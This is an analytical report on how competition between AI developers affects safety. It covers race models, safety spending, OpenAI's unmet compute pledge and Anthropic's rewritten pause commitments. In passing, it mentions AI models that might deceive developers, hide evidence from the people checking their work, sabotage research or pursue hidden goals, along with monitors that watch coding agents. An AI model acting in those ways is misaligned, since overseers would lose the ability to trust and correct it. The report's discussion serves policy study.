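Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that uses them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and chose $\kappa$ to produce that share. The racing figures for three laboratories are therefore inputs to the model, and the 8.3% hurdle follows from them. The other rows in the tables are the model's outputs.

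The results depend most on how much safety researchers are assumed to learn over time. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of safety assessments with a limit on risk could cut the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous AI. Racing laboratories would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

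The calculation fails in two cases that many forecasters would consider realistic:

- If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes laboratories choose to spend 50% on research. With $\kappa$ kept at 0.075, they race at 95%. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, so some of them are in the range where the fit fails.
- If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push laboratories past 50%, and the model needs no contest to explain the race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though those figures do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

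The model can still be fitted to a risk of 25%, but the balance between the contest and the hazard externality changes. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of that gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause. People who think AI is less dangerous therefore have reason to attribute less of the problem to the prize.

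The discount rate may not be constant either. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. Each increase in $r$ raises the hurdle for three racing laboratories by three times that amount, so fear of a catastrophe could make them hurry more. Gan's laboratories also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot slow down once they are far ahead or speed up when a rival catches them.

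### What the models agree on

In all three models, developers understand the danger but accept it because caution helps their rivals win. A smaller prize makes them more careful in the models of Gan and of Armstrong and colleagues, and more competitors usually raise the risk in all three. But an extra competitor has a different effect in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it makes a rival close behind the leader more likely. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it divides the same resources further. In Gan's, it brings its own chips and another chance to take the prize from someone else. A merger of two laboratories that pool their chips is closest to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' case, while a ban on new entrants is closer to Gan's.

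The models differ on whether removing the prize is enough to make developers careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams without enmity take every precaution, because safety only reduces their chance of winning and they don't mind if another team wins. In Gan's model, when there is no prize for speed, laboratories still take twice the risk they would under the common rule, because they are impatient and ignore one another's losses.

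They also seem to disagree about openness because they describe different kinds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can learn how capable their rivals are, so a leader knows when another team is close behind. In Gan's model, laboratories have access to everything their rivals have discovered, so none can be ahead. Published test scores show companies how capable their rivals are without giving them their rivals' discoveries.

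The models differ most on what one careful developer can achieve. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a less careful team overtakes a leader that takes more care than its lead allows, and that team's precautions then decide the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, carry on or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to their existing business.

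## What safety investment is and how much of it there is

Developers in these models choose a single level of care, and the modeller knows exactly what it is. Real companies pay for safety in several ways and keep most of the amounts to themselves. Safety investment means the money, staff, compute or time that a developer spends on making its AI less likely to cause harm. It takes six main forms:

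- research staff, who look for ways to control models and test them for dangerous abilities
- compute for that research, which the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers
- testing before release, by the company's own staff and by outsiders
- delay, when a company holds back a finished model until it has better safeguards
- protection of model weights, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model
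- products not sold, when a company turns down customers or uses that it considers too dangerous

Delay and refused sales cost a company income that it never receives, so even a detailed safety budget would leave them out.

### Spending with two purposes

The most detailed public comparison of companies' precautions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sent nine developers a questionnaire, and five replied. OpenAI told the institute about a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update, which made the model safer for people who needed honest advice and probably also a better product.

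Much of the training that stops models from giving harmful answers has this double effect. Suppose it costs $100 million, and a company that cared only about sales would have spent $80 million of that anyway. All $100 million is safety investment, but a race puts only the remaining $20 million at risk. Competition for customers might increase the $80 million. The institute's questionnaire separates "immediate product safety", such as filters and training on human ratings, from longer-term research, such as work on why a model might deceive its developers. This distinction helps identify the spending at risk, though some longer-term research will also have commercial value.

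Security raises the same problem. A company that secures its model weights keeps them from criminals and hostile states, and also from competitors. Rivalry could therefore increase security spending while research on controlling AI shrinks, and a single total for safety investment would not show the change.

AI agents that do safety work are harder still to count. OpenAI uses one of its strongest reasoning models to read everything its internal coding agents write and do, and to alert staff to suspicious actions. A headcount misses this work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects in its safety policy that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that such systems could deceive people or hide evidence. An hour of an agent's work is worth little if nobody can check it. Compute is probably the best measure, but the same agents can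 help to make models more capable, and only the company knows how much of their work is for safety.

### Staff, papers and grades

The institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight areas of research instead, and Anthropic named several teams.

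Published papers are easier to count. The table shows how many papers on extreme risks each company published from 2023 to May 2026, beside two of its grades in the Index.

| Company | Safety papers | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | C | D | Yes |
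| Meta | 9 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0 | F | F | No |

Together the companies published 22 such papers in 2023, 40 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 24 in the first five months of 2026. Their output is growing, but more slowly than spending on data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that work on responsible AI, a broader field that includes privacy, is expanding but not keeping pace with deployment.

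Paper counts are a weak measure of effort, because one paper may need a thousand times as much compute as another and a company may keep its most useful results secret. The recent rise may also partly reflect a different view of which papers qualify, since the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute then extended it. OpenAI's count fell from 12 in 2024 to nine in 2025, after at least ten safety researchers and leaders named by Fortune (2024) had left. Their departures may not be the reason, since Google DeepMind's count also fell that year, from 11 to nine.

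Seven experts graded the companies using evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only some of the six subject areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the questionnaire. One indicator, whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, measures a policy position rather than spending. The Index is good evidence that Anthropic documents far more safety work than Mistral does, but its grades cannot be used to calculate how much a company spends on safety.

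### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". No other frontier developer had made such a specific public promise about safety, but it went badly.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

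The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The promise also covered a fixed quantity, 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's amount is 2.5% of the total three years later.

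OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It later wrote that it had promised the compute to AI safety in general, not to this team. On that reading, it has until July 2027 to keep the promise, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. In Gan's model, safety research gets 5% of each laboratory's compute, but without published figures we cannot tell whether that is high or low.

Leike more or less blamed competition for the shortage, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and lost. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier. The case shows how easily a company can abandon a vague promise, but not how much of the shortage was due to competition and how much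 to an internal power struggle.

### Testing and delay

Anthropic names the British and American government institutes and METR among the outsiders that have tested its models. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how long any outside tester had continuous access to their latest model before release. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three". The watchdog that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would have 30 days of access before release.

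Besides enough time, testers need the right version of the model. OpenAI gave some testers a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind turned off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. OpenAI said that outside testers finished after its own staff were already using the model widely, which is too late if the danger is that a model might sabotage the company's research.

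The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. This is the best-known evidence that testing has become shorter, and it fits the faster pace of releases. However, it rests on anonymous accounts of one company. GPT-4 was also a new generation of model, while many later releases are modest updates that may need less testing. Showing a trend across the industry would require companies to publish how long they tested each model and by what methods.

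Release delays are easier to see, but it is hard to tell how much of a delay is for safety. OpenAI may have spent some of the months between presenting o3 and releasing it on improving the model. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks, some for under $50. Anthropic restricted access to it and released a successor with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the American government ordered that model suspended. The suspension also cost Anthropic sales, but it was not a safety investment the company chose to make.

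Delaying a model for safety can be expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. By a rough calculation, if a new model would raise sales by a tenth, holding it back for a month would cost about $560 million in revenue. Few research budgets would be that large, so a company that publishes many safety papers but rarely delays its models could give up less for safety than one that delays them and publishes nothing.

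### Grants, security and refused sales

The safety spending that companies publish is mostly grants to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. The Index lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives away $5 million to $15 million a year, though it takes the figure from an outside website's list of grants. The top of that range is less than 0.01% of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026. Companies surely spend far more on their own researchers, so these grants are only a minimum for their total safety spending.

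In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised to invest a much larger sum, at least $1 billion within a year. The money is for curing diseases as well as for "AI resilience", which includes safety research and independent testing. The foundation has not said how it will divide the money between them.

There is no useful figure for how much companies spend on protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies on this spending because, it says, they rarely disclose it.

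Refused sales leave more of a public record. Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Losing the contract was a sacrifice, though a refusal can also win customers and staff who approve of it. The Index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for its other military work.

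### How much would be enough?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, and we can use that figure to put a price on the danger. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head. This counts only people alive today.

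But the money is well spent only if it reduces the risk. Jones assumes that without any spending, AI has a probability $\delta_0$ of killing everyone, and that spending can remove at most a share $\varphi$ of this. If people spend a share $s$ of GDP every year for $T$ years, the remaining risk is

$$\delta = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0+\varphi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{sT},$$

where $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. His baseline is $\delta_0=1\%$, $\varphi=0.5$, $\xi=0.5$ and $T=10$. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In a third of them the best amount was zero.

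The baseline result looks too high given its inputs. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. Smaller amounts do more good per dollar, but even the first dollars would return less than they cost. Jones's equations seem to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount is zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and the baseline 15.8% at a 10% risk.

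Even after that correction, the case is strong for anyone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%. For the United States, 8.3% of GDP is about $2.4 trillion a year, more than three times what the four big cloud companies planned to invest in 2026.

The main objection is that nobody has measured the inputs. Researchers have at least estimated the size of the risk, however roughly, but for $\xi$, the effectiveness of spending, Jones simply tries a wide range of values. If spending a year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a risk of 10%. It is also unclear what trillions of dollars would buy, since there are too few trained safety researchers to spend them. Delaying AI could cost that much, and it is closer to what happened during the pandemic, when most of the cost was activity that people gave up.

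### The same company without rivals

Even without competitors, a company would probably spend less on safety than Jones recommends, because he calculates what is best for society as a whole, while a company counts only its own losses. Spending less than he recommends therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company is racing. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require comparing a company's safety investment with what it would invest if it had no competitors, which nobody can observe.

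The available comparisons, between companies or between a company and its own past, are poor ways to isolate the effect of competition on safety investment. Anthropic and Mistral both face fierce competition, yet Anthropic gets a C+ for safety and Mistral gets an F, so beliefs, money and local law must matter as well. Since 2023 the leading developers have gained rivals, but they have also become much richer, and their models have become more dangerous, which gives them more to test.

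The richest AI companies are not limited by cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion of it. Anthropic is short of chips, skilled people and time, which a race makes scarce. Dated records of how much compute each company gave to safety and how long it tested each model would show whether either fell in the weeks after a rival's release, but only the companies have those records.

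## Company safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies publish little about what they spend on safety, but they publish many promises about it. Anthropic released the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The promises in these frameworks differ in what has to happen before the company must act:

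- Under an *unconditional* promise, a company takes a precaution whatever happens. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.
- A promise *conditional on capability* takes effect when a model can do something dangerous. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards.
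- A promise *conditional on rivals* takes effect, or lapses, because of what other developers do.

A company can make a safety precaution depend on its rivals in two ways. It can promise to take the precaution only if they do, which is a competitor-contingent commitment, or it can take the precaution from the start with an escape clause that lets it stop if they don't follow. Both approaches would have the same result if the company knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it is unsure what they are doing, it keeps taking the precaution under an escape clause but never starts under a competitor-contingent commitment.

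### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. According to Williams and Freund, it made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

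In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. The company could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. The promise therefore depended on rivals well before 2026. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

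The promise did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users who got around the filters. That may be right, but the change also shows that a company can keep a safety promise by changing what the promise requires.

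### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Existing protections stayed in place, but security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model became a recommendation.

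Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It had promised to explain in writing, once a model crossed this threshold, how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". In return, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

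Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change:

- Some safeguards are beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.
- The tests are ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.
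- Governments have been slow to act on safety and have given priority to competitiveness and growth.

In the policy, Anthropic also describes a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

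Formal models give this argument mixed support. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a less careful team overtakes an overcautious leader, but in Gan's model, where all laboratories are equally careful, one that slows down alone still makes the world somewhat safer. A pause makes the world less safe only if the company that pauses is considerably more careful than those that pass it, or does safety research that nobody else would do. Anthropic may well meet this condition, but its rivals can believe that they meet it too.

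Competition is only part of the explanation. A company with no rivals would still face the same ambiguous tests and need outside help to keep out the best government hackers.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agrees that early versions of the policy and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part.

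Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic can be the first company to pass a threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic can reply that it always had an escape clause and could always revise the policy, but the 2024 clause applied only if a rival had already passed a threshold that way or was about to. The company also admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". The old clause would have covered that situation, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise in February.

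A better explanation is that the promise discouraged Anthropic from being honest about its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop work, so it had a strong reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Williams and Freund similarly argue that the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They already thought the company was unlikely to really pause. Although they disliked the rewrite at first, they came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't follow.

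Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still thinks the company should be held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the promise. The dispute is mostly about the damage the change will do. Mowshowitz expects that companies and governments will find it harder to trust one another's commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that far fewer people will be alarmed if a company instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

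Some replacements would have placed little burden on Anthropic. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before any release above a certain capability. A company can keep promises like these whatever its rivals do.

### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 made it explicit that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this is right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an Appendix A that lists three commitments related to competitors:

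| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and to delay as needed until it does |
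| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay while in front is the nearest thing left to the old pause. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and the delay itself uses up the lead. If Anthropic stops and its closest rival carries on at the same pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month. Let $L$ be the lead at the start and $L^{*}$ the smallest lead that Anthropic considers significant. The longest delay the promise can require is then

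$$L-L^{*}.$$

If Anthropic had a six-month lead and its promise to wait applied only while that lead was at least three months, it would have to wait for at most three months. If it needed a year to find a way to control the model, the promise would lapse with most of the work still to do.

The standard of evidence also favours going ahead over delaying. The promise applies only if Anthropic itself judges that there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but the company can end the delay as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant.

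Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them have strong safeguards, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors at this level, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

Mowshowitz points out in a second post that the appendix leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report behind it.

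### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly caused much of the speedup and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it $9\times 9$, or 81, times as effective.

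On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to its stock market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is a forecast.

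The forecast is hard to check because the filing doesn't name the future models or say when Anthropic expects them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

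Meeting the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. The policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models systematically for hidden goals, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic must also report on this work and submit the reports to outside review. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already reached the goal for breaking its own safeguards in October, for its filters against biological weapons. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

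Only Appendix A could require a delay, and its conditions probably don't hold. At the end of August, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic on Epoch's scores, which is hardly a significant lead, though either company may have stronger models that it hasn't released. There is also little sign that every close competitor can show that the risk is contained. The old policy would have put Anthropic in a much harder position. Version 3.0's threshold came from an older one that many people read as requiring security against government hackers. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy under pressure.

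### Other developers' clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote an escape clause into its safety framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because OpenAI has to wait for a release, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the whole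 framework.

Google DeepMind came closer to making its safety commitments depend on competitors. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month depended on rivals less directly. Meta based its danger thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might stay below the threshold because a competitor had already released something just as dangerous.

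xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, made a promise with no exception for rivals. In May 2024 they joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and ten other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can still make allowance for its rivals when it decides how much risk to accept.

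A company can also hold back without having promised to. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result. If so, a company can hold back on its own even in a close race. OpenAI used the example to argue for shared rules.

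### Two promises that both companies keep while racing

Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise to hold back if the other does. Each is completely honest. There are four possible outcomes:

| A | B | A's promise | B's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | Kept | Kept |
| Holds back | Races | Kept | Broken |
| Races | Holds back | Broken | Kept |
| Races | Races | Kept | Kept |

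Two companies can race each other without breaking their promises if neither promised to hold back while the other was racing. An auditor could check both every month for ten years and find them in full compliance each time.

The promises help once both companies have stopped, because neither can start again alone without breaking its promise. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, this removes the temptation to race while the other holds back. But both stopping and both racing are then stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt, so two companies that are already racing can keep racing indefinitely, each waiting for the other to stop.

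One of them can end the wait by stopping first. Suppose A stops for a month whatever B does, and promises to stay stopped for as long as B stops too. B's promise now requires it to stop. If B breaks that promise, A has lost a month.

Stopping first works only if B can see that A has stopped. If B has promised to stop only when it is 90% sure that A has, and the evidence can make it no more than 80% sure, B may go on racing without breaking its promise. A third developer that has promised nothing could also keep A and B racing, because each may have promised to stop only if all its competitors do.

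Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has the same weakness. If every developer adopted it, none would have to be careful first. The "significant lead" clause is different because it requires the leader to act without waiting for anyone. But two developers less than a month apart can each truthfully say they have no such lead.

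## The argument that competition undermines safety

When no promise obliges a company to slow down, its care depends on what precautions cost it and who suffers if it skips them. The usual argument that competition makes developers less careful has four premises:

1. Precautions cost time or resources.
2. A company that falls behind its rivals loses something valuable.
3. Much of the harm from a failure falls on people outside the company.
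4. Customers, courts and regulators do not make the company pay for that harm.

If all four hold, competing developers take fewer precautions than they would choose together. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the economics behind this in 2019.

In an example with invented figures, a company is considering another month of testing. The month would cost it $20 million in wages and late sales if every competitor also waited, and another $40 million in lost customers if it waited alone. Testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but only $30 million of that would fall on the company. The company would therefore test if everyone did, since $30 million is more than the $20 million cost, but it would not test alone at a cost of $60 million.

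In general, let $H$ be the expected harm that a precaution prevents, $f$ the share of it that the company bears, $c$ the cost it pays in any case, and $r$ what it loses to rivals by acting alone. Competition eliminates the precautions for which

$$c<fH<c+r.$$

If customers and courts made the company bear more than 60% of the harm instead of 30%, it would do the testing even if its rivals did not. If it bore less than 20%, it would skip the testing even without rivals, so the race would not be the cause.

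### What precautions cost

Askell and colleagues write that collecting better data, testing systems and studying their effects on society cost money. Some precautions also make a product worse or mean not building it. A carmaker may limit the speed of a self-driving car, or a company may decline to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

Some safety work also makes products better, and companies will do it with or without rivals. The argument doesn't require every precaution to be a burden, because Askell and colleagues assume only that spending on care speeds a company up less than its other options would. Competition threatens the safety work that doesn't earn back its cost, such as months of testing for abilities that no customer asked for.

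### What a company loses by falling behind

Askell and colleagues are least sure of the premise that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they describe their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" in which it does. A company that comes second can watch how regulators treat the first and design its product accordingly, and a short lead probably has only modest commercial value.

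How much competition undermines safety depends on how close the race is. Economists who model perpetual races find that a leader has less reason to give up safety for speed when it is further ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that either could lose its position by pausing for a few weeks, and executives may fear losing it even if it is worth little.

### Who suffers when a system fails

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues use the case to show that a faulty product can injure people who never bought it, such as pedestrians and other drivers. AI can also harm many people who didn't buy it. For example, a biased program that predicts which defendants are dangerous harms the defendants, not the court that bought it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have so many causes that it is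 hard to hold any one company responsible.

A developer has a real reason to prevent accidents, because they would lose it customers and a catastrophe could destroy it along with everyone else. But a company cannot lose more than it has. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* put Anthropic's value at $900 billion in May 2026. If an accident did $9 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth that much, its owners would bear a tenth of the loss.

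A rival's accident can harm even a careful company. In the models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers race even though they know that any catastrophe will hit them too. Damage to reputation spreads similarly, because one developer's accident could bring strict regulation on all of them. Each company therefore wants its rivals to be careful, but that doesn't make it worthwhile for any of them to slow down first.

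### Customers, courts and insurers

In the standard economics of product safety, buyers pay less for products they know to be dangerous, and courts and regulators deal with the dangers buyers miss. Askell and colleagues doubted that any of these safeguards would work as well for AI as for older industries. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, just as passengers cannot judge the safety of an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor method if one failure could be irreversible. Developers may not know how dangerous their models are either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it has to pay for every accident.

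Business customers are in a stronger position than individuals. A bank can test an AI agent for months before trusting it with accounts, demand guarantees, and leave if the agent makes expensive mistakes. This gives developers good reason to build models that don't delete files or leak data. It gives them much less reason to stop a model from helping a stranger make a weapon, because the bank loses no more from that than anyone else. Some customers even want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in the dispute described below.

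Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers if the victims can prove who caused it and the company has the money. A company with $10 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion accident can expect to pay $10 million. Its expected payment is the same if the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, because it can't pay more than it has, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance could charge companies for danger in advance, with lower premiums for those that take more care. But insurers would have to measure the danger, and Askell and colleagues point out that some losses would be too large for insurers too.

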